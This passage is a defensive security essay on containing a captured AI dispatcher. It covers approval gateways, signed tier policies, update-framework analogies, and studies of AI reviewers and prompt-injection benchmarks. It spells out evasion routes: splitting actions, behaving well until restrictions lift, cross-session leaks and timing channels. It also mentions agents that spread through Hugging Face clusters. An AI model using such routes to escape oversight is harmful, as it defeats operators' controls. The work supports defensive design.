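The fix left self-administration in place. Its advantage is that changes to the rules face the same delay and publicity as any other change, but it also lets the machinery change the rules that are supposed to control it. The firm in the illustration would make a similar mistake if it let the dispatcher deploy new versions of the gateway or the approval service. If someone then mistakenly approved a doctored version of the approval service, the attacker could use it to produce every other approval. Both programs need updates like any other production service, but the firm should update them by a separate route, with credentials that the dispatcher never holds. The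 gateway should also load one version of the tier policy before it examines a request and use that version until the request is finished.

### Who assigns the tier

A dispatcher that labels its own requests can label a deletion as a read, so the gateway has to work out the tier from the action. jitsudo, a tool that gives engineers temporary access to cloud systems, follows this principle. Its *Approval Model* describes a policy engine that either grants each request, sends it to an AI reviewer or sends it to a human. The engine also uses the organisation's level of trust in the requester, which runs from 0 to 4 and can be set only by administrators.

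One of jitsudo's sample rules chooses the AI reviewer instead of a human if the stated reason links to an active incident. The requester writes that reason and so regains some influence over who reviews the request. A compromised dispatcher might be able to cite a real incident unrelated to its request. The rule limits the damage by excluding the most powerful roles, but it would be safer to look up the link in the incident system, where the dispatcher cannot edit it.

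jitsudo also has an emergency procedure that skips every approval, issues credentials immediately and sends out alerts. Requesters at the highest trust level are eligible for it. A dispatcher should never be at that level, however reliable it has been, because an attacker who captures it would inherit the exemption.

### Signatures and version numbers

The gateway must also check that the tier policy is genuine. In the illustration, the two policy owners sign each version with keys that neither the dispatcher nor the pipeline can use, and the gateway rejects any version that lacks either signature. Even an attacker who reached the pipeline could then get the gateway to accept only policies that both owners had signed.

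Signatures do not prevent an attacker from delivering an old policy. If last year's policy required no approval for deployments, its signature is still valid, and the attacker could use it to deploy without approval. Each version therefore needs a number, and the gateway should refuse any number lower than the highest it has already accepted. An attacker might also withhold a new, stricter version to keep the gateway using the current one. An expiry date limits how long this works. With a one-week expiry, the gateway would stop everything above Tier 0 within seven days if no new policy arrived. The owners would have to sign a fresh copy every week, and if one of them forgot, deployments would stop.

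Rules can also change between an approval and the action. Suppose a colleague approves a deployment under version 12 of the rules, which requires one approval, and version 13 then takes effect and requires two. The gateway should apply version 13 and wait for the second approval. OpenClaw's flaw with queued actions, described earlier, came from skipping this step.

### Raising a tier but never lowering it

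The dispatcher sometimes has information that the policy does not cover. A new version of the billing service is routine on most days but risky on the day the firm sends out its invoices. It is reasonable to let the dispatcher ask for more approval than the policy requires, as long as it cannot ask for less. Let p(a) be the tier that the policy assigns to action a, and q the tier that the dispatcher requests. The gateway uses

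max(p(a), q).

A captured dispatcher can choose any q, but the result never falls below p(a). The dispatcher could still raise the tier of every restart and overwhelm the approvers with requests, so the gateway should limit how many raised requests can wait at once and refuse the rest.

### Counting split actions together

Suppose a firm often gets requests from customers to delete their data, so it relaxes its policy to let the dispatcher delete up to ten customer records without approval. If the gateway checks each request separately, an attacker can delete 10,000 records in 1,000 requests without any approval.

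The gateway should assign the tier from a running total. If request i deletes mᵢ records, the total is

M = Σ mᵢ,

summed over the current request and all those carried out in the previous 24 hours. A request that takes M above ten goes to Tier 3. The attacker can then delete only ten records a day without approval and would need almost three years to delete 10,000. Honest requests count towards the same total, so on a day when twelve customers each ask the firm to delete one record, the last two have to wait for approval. The firm could raise the threshold to 15, at the price of five more records a day for an attacker.

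A total works only for things the gateway can count. Splitting an action into steps can also disguise it, as when a program saves a harmless-looking file and runs it a minute later. Anthropic's automated reviewer is supposed to judge the contents of such a file when the agent runs it, and it treats chained commands as one action. A gateway that accepts only a short list of fully written-out operations avoids most of this problem, because "run this file" is not on the list.

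### Actions that the policy does not list

No policy covers every request, so each policy needs a default rule for requests that match no other rule. jitsudo sends these to a human, and Anthropic's system sends them to its automated reviewer. Refusing them is safer for the firm in the illustration, because a gateway that cannot interpret an action also cannot show an approver what the action would do. The approver would have to decide based on the dispatcher's description alone.

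Engineers will meet these refusals whenever a supplier adds a feature, and some will write a broad rule to avoid them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which in effect allows anything, because a short program can do whatever a command can. Anthropic's automatic mode ignores rules that broad. The firm can avoid the problem by defining its policy by effects on targets, such as "restart the billing service", and never by which program may run.

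### Harm and reversibility

The tiers depend on harm and reversibility, and a rough estimate combines the two. If an action costs d per hour until someone reverses it, the reversal takes t hours and r is the loss that remains afterwards, the harm is

h = d × t + r.

In an example with invented figures, a restart that costs $100 an hour and lasts one minute does less than $2 of harm. A faulty billing release that costs $2,000 an hour for three hours and requires $1,000 in refunds does $7,000 of harm. If a customer database is deleted without a backup, the remaining harm, r, might be $500,000, and a faster response would not reduce it. Deletions therefore need approval beforehand, but good monitoring may be enough for restarts.

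Anthropic uses reversibility in much the same way. Its automatic mode lets the agent read and search files without review, and also edit files in the current project, because people can inspect those edits later in the project's version history. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer. When Anthropic later graded the harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

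Although a leak changes nothing in the company's systems, it is at the top of the scale because nobody can take back a copy. By this standard, the illustration's Tier 0 is too permissive, because reading customer records without approval may be harmful, unlike reading service status.

The firm also needs other records to undo actions. It can return to the previous billing version only if a copy still exists, and it can recover deleted customers only from a backup. If the dispatcher could delete old versions and backups, the firm would have to treat deployments as irreversible too and move them to Tier 3.

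### Why more approvals can protect less

Putting every action in a high tier may not be the safest choice, because each extra request takes some of the approver's attention. Recent figures from Claude Code suggest that people have little to spare. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced an automatic mode on 24 March. In describing that mode, Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and by August its figure was 97%. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so a high acceptance rate does not by itself show carelessness.

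In a more direct experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures come from a company that was arguing for fewer prompts. The testers also were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose service might fail. People who reached a fiftieth prompt may differ from those who saw the dangerous prompt early. Still, the decline is large, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also approved many unsafe requests.

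The decline can cancel the benefit of a second approver. If each of two people independently catches a bad request with probability c, at least one of them catches it with probability

1 − (1 − c)².

This is about 31% for c = 17% and just under 10% for c = 5%, so two tired approvers do worse than one fresh approver. Real pairs may do even worse, because each approver may assume the other has checked.

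Requiring approval for restarts would prevent an attacker from making 160 of them overnight. But it could add up to 160 requests in an eight-hour day for the people who also decide on deployments and deletions. It is better for the firm to keep restarts in Tier 1, with their rate limit, and save the approvers' attention for Tiers 2 and 3.

Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of the rejected plans must have been safe, with the user simply preferring a different design. The difference is still a reason to ask people to approve a whole deployment, written out in full, instead of each of its twenty steps.

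Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) and did equally well late in a session. It did less well on dangerous actions that agents had really attempted, missing 17% of 52. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted a vague earlier remark by the user, such as "clean up the PR", as consent. Tying each approval to one exact action prevents that mistake. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. jitsudo also treats an AI approver more strictly than an AI requester, because a bad approval removes the check that could otherwise stop a bad request. Its AI reviewer must pass a request to a human whenever it is unsure.

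### Tiers that tighten during an attack

In the designs so far, an action needs the same approval during a break-in as at any other time. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for AI agents that becomes stricter when it detects an attack. It sorts tools into five tiers: reading, writing, code execution, network access and destructive actions. All five are available at first. After a detected attack, the system restores the last saved state and removes the destructive tools. If it detects further attacks, it removes network access, then code execution, then writing. It gives back one tier after a run of safe actions (five in the paper's example).

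The share of runs with unsafe behaviour fell from 51.2% to 28.7% with the DeepSeek-V3.2 model in its ordinary mode and the simplest of three agent designs. Across all three designs and both of the model's modes, the share was between 26% and 39% with the system on. The main results cover all of the system's defences together, including input filters and an AI judge, so they do not show how much the falling ceiling contributes. Lin and colleagues also used simulated tools and had another AI model grade the runs.

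The main difficulty in applying the paper to a captured dispatcher is that it assumes the attacker can plant text and alter tool descriptions but cannot modify the harness, which contains all these defences. Someone who has taken over the dispatcher can modify the harness, so the ceiling would have to move to the gateway. The gateway has useful warning signs of its own, such as a package that does not match its approval.

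Automatic recovery is also unsuitable, because the gateway would have to judge from the dispatcher's behaviour that the danger had passed, and an attacker can behave well for as long as it takes. At five safe actions per tier, 20 harmless reads would restore everything. It is safer to let software lower the ceiling but require a person to raise it. A false alarm would then delay deployments until someone raised the ceiling, and an attacker could cause one on purpose. That adds little to the attacker's power, because whoever controls the dispatcher can already stop deployments by not carrying them out.

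With fixed tiers, an owner can calculate the blast radius in advance. A falling ceiling reduces the harm only if something detects the attack, and an attacker who stays within the normal pattern may never be detected. The firm should therefore calculate the worst case with the ceiling at its highest and treat any lowering as extra protection.

### Agents that propose changes but cannot write them

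The table of protected records would be shorter if the dispatcher could not write anything. *ESAA* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) proposes a design close to this for AI agents that develop software. An agent cannot edit the project, so it sends a structured message containing a proposed file change or a problem report. A separate, conventional program called the orchestrator checks the message against a fixed format and a contract that lists what each type of task may do. The orchestrator rejects messages that break these rules and makes the changes proposed in the others.

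The orchestrator records every step in an append-only log and computes the project's current status from that log, so there is no separate status record to edit. To verify the status, it replays the log from the beginning and compares digests. Completed tasks stay completed. If someone finds a defect later, the orchestrator opens a new task instead of changing the old entry.

In the illustration, the agent only makes requests, and the orchestrator acts as the dispatcher. An attacker who captured the agent could propose any change but would have no credential to make it. An attacker who captured the orchestrator could make any change, because the orchestrator both holds the write rights and enforces the contracts. The orchestrator would therefore still need an independent gateway in front of it.

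Dos Santos Filho reports two case studies. In the first, AI coding tools built a simple web page in nine tasks, partly to simulate how the orchestrator would behave. In the second, four AI models worked at the same time on a dashboard for a clinic and finished 31 of the 50 tasks in about 15 hours. The orchestrator rejected no messages in either project, and the replayed status matched the stored status.

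The studies show that current models can keep to a strict message format for hours and that several can share one log. They are weak evidence about security, because nobody attacked either project and no messages were rejected, so we can't tell how well the orchestrator stops a bad one. The second project's log contains 30 completed tasks while the paper counts 31, which is awkward because the design derives its status from its log. That project also stopped logging each file change as a separate event, on the grounds that a reader can infer the changes from the other entries, but an investigator who suspects the dispatcher needs the changes themselves.

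The published message format allows agents to propose changes to the log and the contracts, a gap that the table above would have revealed. It accepts proposed changes in two folders, one for source code and one called .roadmap, which holds the log and contracts alongside specifications that agents have good reason to write. A contract could forbid an agent to change the log and contracts, but the format alone does not. Moving them outside these two folders would be a simple fix.

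The digests in ESAA detect a status that does not match the log. They offer no protection against someone who can rewrite both, because that person can also recompute the digest. A common remedy is to chain the entries. If eₙ is the n-th entry and H the digest function, each entry is stored with

dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁, eₙ),

so a change to an early entry alters every later digest. An attacker with full control of the log could recompute the whole chain. The firm therefore has to copy the latest digest at short intervals to a system where the dispatcher has no write path, such as a storage account that belongs to the auditors. If it does so every ten minutes, an attacker can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of the log without leaving a mismatch.

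## What harm can a dispatcher still do when every limit holds?

Suppose the firm in the illustration has followed all the advice so far. The dispatcher can no longer push to the pipeline repository. The gateway checks each deployment and deletion against an exact approval and holds the credentials for both. Two owners sign every version of the tier policy. An attacker who captures the dispatcher can still misuse the rights it needs for its job, or stop it from acting when it should.

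| Subject | What the dispatcher cannot do | What it still can do | What limits that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved actions | Change the package, target or settings | Withhold the action | A deadline and a second dispatcher |
| Timing | Act twice, or after the approval expires | Delay until the worst moment before the expiry | A shorter approval |
| Order | Break a condition written into the request | Reorder actions whose requests state no condition | Ordering conditions |
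| Restarts | Exceed 20 in any hour | Use up the allowance | A separate allowance for the second dispatcher |
| Reading | Open backups or stored keys | Leak whatever it may read | Fewer rights to read, and no route out |
| Combinations | Anything that none of its rights covers | Combine permitted actions to harmful effect | A ban on certain combinations |
| Reports | Edit the gateway's receipts | Give engineers false reports | Receipts written by the target |

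None of these powers lets the attacker install new code or delete a record without someone's agreement to the deletion. But the attacker can combine them to do serious harm. Suppose version 4.2 of the billing service closes a security flaw. The attacker reads about the flaw in the request queue, withholds the deployment and breaks into version 4.1 in the meantime. The dispatcher has to be able to read the queue, and it needs no permission to withhold a deployment. The firm can make this attack harder by giving the dispatcher only the fields it needs to carry out a request, without the engineer's note about the flaw.

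### Withholding, delaying and reordering

No permission system can force a dispatcher to act, so the firm has to notice when nothing happens and have another way to complete the action. In the earlier example, a colleague approves the billing deployment at 14:02 and the approval expires at 14:17. If the gateway has written no receipt by 14:10, the approval service can alert the engineer and pass the same approval to a second dispatcher on a separate machine. The attacker has delayed the repair by about eight minutes. The approval's single-use number ensures that only one of the two dispatchers can deploy. A message from the first dispatcher that the work is "in progress" must not extend the 14:10 deadline.

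The second dispatcher is also one more program that an attacker could capture. If each has a 5% chance of being captured in a year (an invented figure) and the two chances are independent, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one is captured and a 0.25% chance that both are, which would leave nothing to carry out approved work. The added risk is worth taking only because a captured dispatcher can do so little here. The firm should also split the existing allowance of 20 restarts an hour equally between the dispatchers, so that a captured one cannot use up the other's share during an outage.

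Reordering is harder to notice, because every action has a valid approval. Suppose colleagues approve four actions in one afternoon: deploying a program that copies closed accounts to an archive, deleting the originals, deploying a new accounts service, and deploying a billing version that relies on it. The attacker can run any of them in any order and leave out the rest, which gives

Σ 4!/(4 − k)! = 1 + 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 65

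possible sequences, where k is the number of actions run, from 0 to 4. The approvers probably had one sequence in mind. In several of the others, the deletion comes before the copying.

If each request requires the previous step to have finished, only five sequences remain, because the attacker can only choose where to stop. The condition has to describe the result that matters, so the deletion should require a complete archive, not just a deployed copying program. Because the attacker can still stop partway, the firm should plan the steps so that the state after each one is acceptable.

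### Keys that programs use and keys that people use

People who design software updates have worked on this problem for longer. A computer looking for updates has to rely on a server that is online all day and therefore exposed to attackers. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, examined what attackers gain by stealing the keys that sign updates. They designed The Update Framework to limit the damage. It divides the signing among four roles:

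- **Root** lists the keys that computers should accept for every role, including its own.
- **Targets** lists the files that computers may install, with their digests.
- **Snapshot** (called "release" in 2010) states which versions of these lists belong together.
- **Timestamp** states which snapshot is the latest, in a short-lived file that a program signs again and again.

The timestamp key has to be online because a program uses it constantly, but people can keep the root and targets keys offline. Under The Update Framework's specification, keys that programs use automatically must not be the ones that computers ultimately trust for the files they install. Separating approval authority from the dispatcher follows the same principle.

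Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with various combinations of keys, assuming the attacker can also answer computers' update requests. The table lists the main cases.

| Keys the attacker controls | Install malicious software | Hide new updates | Mix files that do not belong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | For a limited time | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
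| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | For a limited time | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | For a limited time | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A dispatcher that withholds an approved deployment is doing the same thing as an attacker who hides software updates. In The Update Framework, an attacker with the timestamp key can keep signing last month's snapshot as the latest until a file that the attacker cannot re-sign expires. The computer can then detect that something is wrong, but it still has no update. The framework guarantees no more than this, because anyone who controls a computer's whole connection can always block its downloads. If only one download server is bad, the computer can get the update from another. A second dispatcher is useful for the same reason.

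The snapshot role is a precedent for ordering conditions. Without it, an attacker could combine a new program with an old, flawed version of a library it uses, even though people had signed both.

Keeping a key in secure hardware does not change the table. In August 2008, an attacker broke into a Red Hat signing system and used it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Red Hat believed its hardware had protected the key itself. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to have any file signed as equivalent to holding the key. So if the firm's approval service signs whatever the dispatcher submits, it makes no difference that the dispatcher cannot copy the signing key.

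The rule about automatic keys can be impractical to follow, as it is for PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Developers expect each upload to be available at once, and PyPI already had more than two million files in 2019, so administrators could not sign each one by hand. *PEP 458*, a proposal for securing PyPI with The Update Framework, therefore lets PyPI sign files with an online key. This protects users from a tampered copy on somebody else's download server, but not from an attacker who takes over PyPI and can then sign malicious files. The proposal allows one shared key for the online roles, since an intruder on the server would presumably get all the online keys anyway. Administrators could still use their offline keys to revoke the online key and restore the files from the last good snapshot. A stricter proposal, *PEP 480*, has developers sign their own packages.

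By placing restarts in Tier 1, the firm has in effect let the dispatcher decide on restarts. It makes the same choice for every action it wants to happen while nobody is awake.

### What a captured director can send to a car

A modern car contains dozens of computers, called control units, for parts such as the brakes and locks. Uptane is a standard for updating their software. It adapts The Update Framework to a design that closely resembles a dispatcher with a separate approval authority. People sign the available software, usually at long intervals, and place it in an Image repository. An automated Director looks up each car in a database and signs instructions about which software each unit should install. The car's main unit downloads both sets of signed data and rejects any file whose name, length or digest differs between them.

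A compromised Director cannot send new code to a unit that checks both signatures. It can only choose among files that people have already signed. A release counter narrows that choice by stopping a unit from going back to an older version, and a hardware identifier stops it from accepting software meant for another model. Uptane recommends both fields but does not require them. A manufacturer that leaves them out may let a compromised Director reinstall a version with a known flaw.

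Even with both fields, the Director can withhold a repair from one car or from all of them. It also decides which versions go together, so it could update one unit and leave another on an older, incompatible version, even though every file has a valid signature. In the illustration, the dispatcher could similarly run only some of the approved deployments.

Some control units are too slow or have too little memory to check everything, so Uptane lets them check only the Director's signature. Uptane's deployment guide warns that an attacker who holds the Director's signing key and can send messages to such a unit could make it install malicious software. The main unit still has to check both signatures, so the attacker would normally have to bypass it. The firm would have the same weakness if an old internal server accepted deployments on the dispatcher's request alone because nobody had adapted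 it to the gateway.

A dispatcher's false reports can lead people to approve harmful requests. If it claims that a successful deployment failed and damaged some records, a worried engineer may request an unnecessary deletion, and two colleagues may approve it. In the illustration, the gateway's receipt proves only that the gateway forwarded version 4.2, but a report signed by the billing server would show what the server is running. In cars, each control unit signs a report of this kind, which includes the software file's digest and a number that changes every time so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

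In Uptane, cars send their reports to the Director. A captured Director could discard these reports, or forge them if a unit signs with a symmetric key, because the Director's database holds the same key. With an asymmetric key pair, the database needs only the public key, which can check a signature but not create one. The firm should therefore give its servers asymmetric key pairs and have them send receipts straight to the approval service, where approvers can see them next to each new request.

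### Budgets for delegated work

Some dispatchers divide a task and hand parts of it to helpers, which may do the same again, whereas an update server chooses among finished files. An attacker could capture any of these helpers. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a gateway for this situation, called the Agentic Principal Chain. The gateway narrows the rights passed to the helper at each handover. Before each action, it checks the helper's identity, rights and remaining budget, and any approval the action needs. It also checks whether the action suits the declared task and whether the log can record it, and compares the action with what the same session has already done.

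The budget gives blast radius a precise definition. Let Rᵢ be the resources that the i-th participant in the chain may use, and blast(r) a score from 0 to 1 for the harm possible through resource r. Let βᵢ be the participant's ceiling and uᵢ the amount already spent. The blast radius is the set

BRᵢ = {r ∈ Rᵢ : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − uᵢ}.

The set of resources within the participant's remaining budget shrinks as the session goes on. By default, a resource's score is 0.4 times the breadth of the possible harm, plus 0.4 times its irreversibility, plus 0.2 times the sensitivity of the data. In Muruaga's examples, a production database scores 0.88, a customer's personal record 0.72, a shared team document 0.40 and a calendar entry 0.14.

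Suppose the user starts with a ceiling of 1. Muruaga's default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each handover, so the first agent gets 0.7 and its helper gets 0.49. Even 0.7 is too low to access the customer record. The helper can open the shared document unless someone in the chain has already changed a calendar entry, which would leave the helper with 0.35, too little to open the document.

Muruaga proves that the set never grows from one participant to the next. The gateway ensures three things at each handover:

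Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₋₁, βᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁ and uᵢ ≥ uᵢ₋₁.

The last two give βᵢ − uᵢ ≤ βᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ₋₁, so the helper has no more budget left than the participant that delegated the work. If the helper has permission and enough budget to use a resource, the delegating participant does too. Therefore BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁, and the same step applies at every handover.

An attacker therefore gains nothing by capturing a helper instead of the dispatcher that delegates to it. However, the theorem allows the two sets to be equal, so delegation reduces the harm only if someone sets lower ceilings or narrower rights. The theorem also covers only a single chain. If a dispatcher delegates to two helpers at once, each starts with the same remaining budget, and together they could use twice that amount unless the gateway keeps one total for both. The result also depends on accurate scores. If an administrator mistakenly gives the customer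 database a score of 0.2, an attacker can reach it even though the proof still holds.

### Forbidden combinations

A budget does not prevent harm from two actions that each use little of it and are dangerous only together. The standard example is an agent that may read confidential files and send email. Each action is permitted, but reading the files and then sending email can leak them.

In the Agentic Principal Chain, an administrator writes a list X of pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. The gateway records the type of every action it admits. If X pairs reading a confidential file with emailing an outside address, the gateway refuses whichever action comes second, because it has already recorded the first. This prevents any leak that requires both actions in the same session.

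That argument holds only if X contains a pair for every outcome the firm wants to prevent and stays the same throughout the session. The gateway must also handle requests one at a time, since two that arrived together could each pass before the gateway recorded the other. An attacker may avoid the forbidden pairs by adding intermediate steps, such as reading a file, copying its contents into another document and sending that document to a colleague's account. Muruaga therefore also allows bans on longer ordered sequences.

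The rule is cruder than the monitor built by Hossain and colleagues, which tracks which data went into which file. A gateway that looks only at types of action will block a harmless email about lunch because the agent read a confidential file an hour earlier. But it does not have to trace what the agent did with the file in between, which is an advantage when an attacker controls the agent.

### How the ban performed

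Muruaga tested the system on existing collections of attacks. InjecAgent contains 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants text to make an AI agent misuse its tools. AgentDojo simulates an office, a bank, a travel agency and a Slack workspace. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
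| The same cases, with one pair missing from X | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, harm by a single action (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, data theft | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The InjecAgent test involved no live model. Muruaga assumed that the agent would attempt every attack and computed whether the gateway would stop it. The 0% result is therefore close to a restatement of the rules, because every theft in the collection needed a forbidden pair and the list contained all of those pairs. A more informative result is that leaving one pair off the list let about 217 of the 544 thefts through, and nothing in the gateway's normal operation would have revealed the gap.

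About 308 of the 510 single-action attacks also got through. A ban on combinations cannot stop a payment to the wrong account if the agent may make payments. Stopping that payment requires a check on the action's values, such as the exact approvals described earlier.

The list also depends on someone labeling each tool correctly. In Agent Security Bench, another collection, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because tools that export data were labeled "write" instead of "send". Muruaga reports that the existing ban on reading and then sending would have blocked these attacks if the tools had been labeled correctly.

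The AgentDojo test is the closest to a captured dispatcher. It covered 609 pairs of a user's task and an attack. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the model's first legitimate tool call, so it did not matter whether the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, would have resisted the planted text. With the system on, 18 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task. For example, a user who asks for a calendar entry has authorised the type of action an attacker needs to create a false one. The other four deleted a file after reading one, a combination that was missing from X. The inserted call always came at the same point, whereas a real attacker could spread an attack over many calls and learn from each refusal.

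This level of security noticeably reduced the amount of useful work completed. Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved those requests. The drop varied widely between settings. In the Slack workspace, completion fell from 73% to 60% even with the simulated human, while in the travel agency it hardly changed. A dispatcher with a short list of fixed operations would probably lose less than a general assistant, because its owner can work out in advance which combinations it needs.

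All of this evidence comes from the system's author. Muruaga wrote the rules for these particular collections, corrected faulty settings before the final runs and designed the 23 additional attacks meant to defeat the system. In his own comparison, an earlier system called Progent, which checks each tool call against written rules, also stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks. The results therefore do not show that banning combinations is the only way to get this protection.

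One of the 23 attacks got through, as Muruaga had expected. The gateway's record covers a single session, so an agent can read a file in one session and send it in the next. This is a serious gap for a captured dispatcher, which can store what it has read and wait for the next session. A dispatcher that runs for months also has no natural sessions. The firm could make the record permanent, but the dispatcher would then lose the right to send anything as soon as it read a customer's data.

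It is simpler to split the two rights between programs, so that the one that can read customer records has no route to the outside and the one that can send messages cannot read the records. The firm also has to block the dispatcher's direct connections to the internet. Some risk remains, because a program can leak a secret through the timing of permitted restarts, and such leaks are hard to test for.

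### When two components fall together

The guarantees so far depend on the attacker having captured only part of the system. Muruaga assumes that the gateway, the policy and the approval service stay safe, and Uptane excludes an attacker who controls both repositories. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face spread from one worker to 41 and then to several clusters, so the firm should also work out what happens if a second component is compromised along with the dispatcher.

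| Captured with the dispatcher | If that component's word is enough | If two people sign and the check still works |
|---|---|---|
| Approval service | Any deployment or deletion | Withholding approvals, or misleading the approvers |
| Policy repository | Any deployment or deletion | Keeping the current policy until it expires |
| Gateway | Any deployment or deletion | No improvement unless the targets also check the signatures |

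The approval service in the illustration signs approvals with its own key. An attacker who controls both the service and the dispatcher can therefore forge an approval for any deployment or deletion, naming any two colleagues as approvers, and the gateway would accept it. To prevent this, each approver can sign with a personal key on a separate device, while the service only collects the signatures. An attacker would then need two people's keys to delete customer records.

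A compromised dispatcher could still show both approvers a false description and collect their genuine signatures for a different action. The second approver adds little protection if both see the same false description, so at least one of them should view the action through a separate program that the dispatcher cannot alter.

Tier 2 is still a weak point, because a deployment needs only one approval. An attacker who controls the dispatcher and one colleague's key could install a doctored billing service. If that service has its own right to delete customers, the attacker could use it to bypass the two approvals that Tier 3 requires. The firm should require two approvals for deploying any service whose rights include a Tier 3 action.

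An attacker who captures the policy repository gains much less, because the two owners sign the policy with keys stored elsewhere. The attacker can only withhold new versions until the current one expires and the gateway stops everything above Tier 0. The firm then can't deploy for a while, but it doesn't lose its customer records. If the repository's server signed the policy automatically, the attacker could change the policy to allow deletions without approval.

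The gateway is the worst component for an attacker to control. It holds the credentials for deployments and deletions and also checks the approvals, so the attacker could skip the checks and would barely need the dispatcher. Requiring five approvers instead of two would not help, because nothing would be verifying their signatures.

Protection against a captured gateway has to come from the targets. The production servers could check the approvers' signatures themselves before running a new package, and the database could do the same before a deletion. Similarly, a car using Uptane checks both the Director and the Image repository, so it survives the loss of either. Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos (2023) describe Uptane as requiring agreement between repositories with different security properties. The two checks should also differ in how they work and who runs them, because two copies of the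 same gateway would probably share the same flaw. Where a database cannot check signatures, the firm needs a backup that neither the gateway nor the dispatcher can delete.

### What two signatures add

If an action needs t signatures from a group of n people, an attacker with t − 1 of their keys cannot carry it out. Suppose each key has an independent chance q of being stolen in a year. The chance that the attacker gets enough keys is

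P = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

summed over k from t to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The table uses an invented q of 5%. It also shows how often an action would have to wait if each person were unavailable 20% of the time.

| Signatures needed | Chance that an attacker gets enough keys | Chance that too few people are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 20% |
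| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 36% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 10.4% |
| 2 of 10 | 8.6% | Less than 0.01% |

The number of approvers matters as much as the number of signatures required. Requiring two signatures from a group of three is safer than requiring one from a single person, and it also causes fewer delays. But if the firm makes all ten of its engineers approvers so that somebody is always available, an attacker is more likely to steal two of their keys than to steal a sole approver's key.

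These figures hold only if the thefts are independent. Samuel and colleagues advise storing the keys on separate systems under different passwords, because keys kept together are as weak as a single key. They also recommend creating the keys with different software, since a flaw in one program could make every key it produced easy to guess. If two approvers keep their keys in the same password manager, the 0.25% in the table rises back to about 5%.

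The approver list needs at least as much protection as a deletion. Anyone who can change it alone can add two accounts and approve everything with them. In The Update Framework, the root keys protect the equivalent list. The Python project recommends at least two root signers for PyPI, with the keys kept offline and used very rarely. Two other roles sign only a fixed assignment of duties, and the project recommends destroying their keys after use so nobody can steal them later.

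Recovery also depends on the root keys. As long as the attacker has too few of them, the key holders can sign a new list without the stolen keys, and computers will accept it. If the attacker has enough, The Update Framework advises assuming that the affected machines already contain malicious software, and says a safe recovery is nearly impossible. The firm would then have to rebuild the gateway and each target from copies that the attacker could not have changed, and deliver a new approver list to them by hand.

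## How are the limits written as invariants and tested?

So far, the limits in the illustration are only design decisions. The firm may believe that its dispatcher cannot approve anything when a permission someone added last month lets it do so. To check each limit, the firm has to write it as an invariant, a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach, whatever the dispatcher does, and know what would prove that statement false.

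### A statement that one observation can refute

"The dispatcher cannot approve" is too vague to test. It could mean that the approval service shows no approve button to the dispatcher's account, which would still be true if the dispatcher could write directly to the approval database. A testable version has four parts:

- **Subject:** anyone who holds the dispatcher's credentials or any right in its reachable set.
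- **Forbidden effect:** a Tier 2 or 3 change to a target without enough live approvals for that exact action.
- **States covered:** all of them, including an outage, a restart of the gateway and the moment a new tier policy takes effect.
- **Refuting observation:** one change on a target that lacks matching approvals.

The invariants apply to whoever holds the credentials rather than to the dispatcher's program, because an attacker can replace the program. They forbid changes to the target, not commands, because deleted records are gone whether the deletion came through the gateway or a forgotten script.

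In symbols, let e be a Tier 2 or 3 change, M(e) the set of people whose live approvals match it, and k(e) the number of approvals that the tier policy requires. The invariant is

|M(e)| ≥ k(e) for every e that takes effect.

M(e) is a set of people, so two approvals from one person count once. Both M(e) and k(e) refer to the moment before the change, because otherwise a change could rewrite the rules that apply to it, as batches could in OpenZeppelin's timelock. A dispatcher on the approver list could by itself satisfy the inequality for a deployment, so the firm needs a separate invariant to prevent this.

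### Eight invariants for the firm

| | Invariant | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No Tier 2 or 3 effect occurs without the required live, matching approvals | Request a deployment with no approval, a withdrawn one and one for another package; the target must not change |
| 2 | No approval produces two effects | Deploy version 4.2, return to 4.1 under a second approval, then present the first approval again; 4.1 must keep running |
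| 3 | The dispatcher's reachable set includes no right to change a protected record | Recompute the set from the live permission systems and attempt a write to each record |
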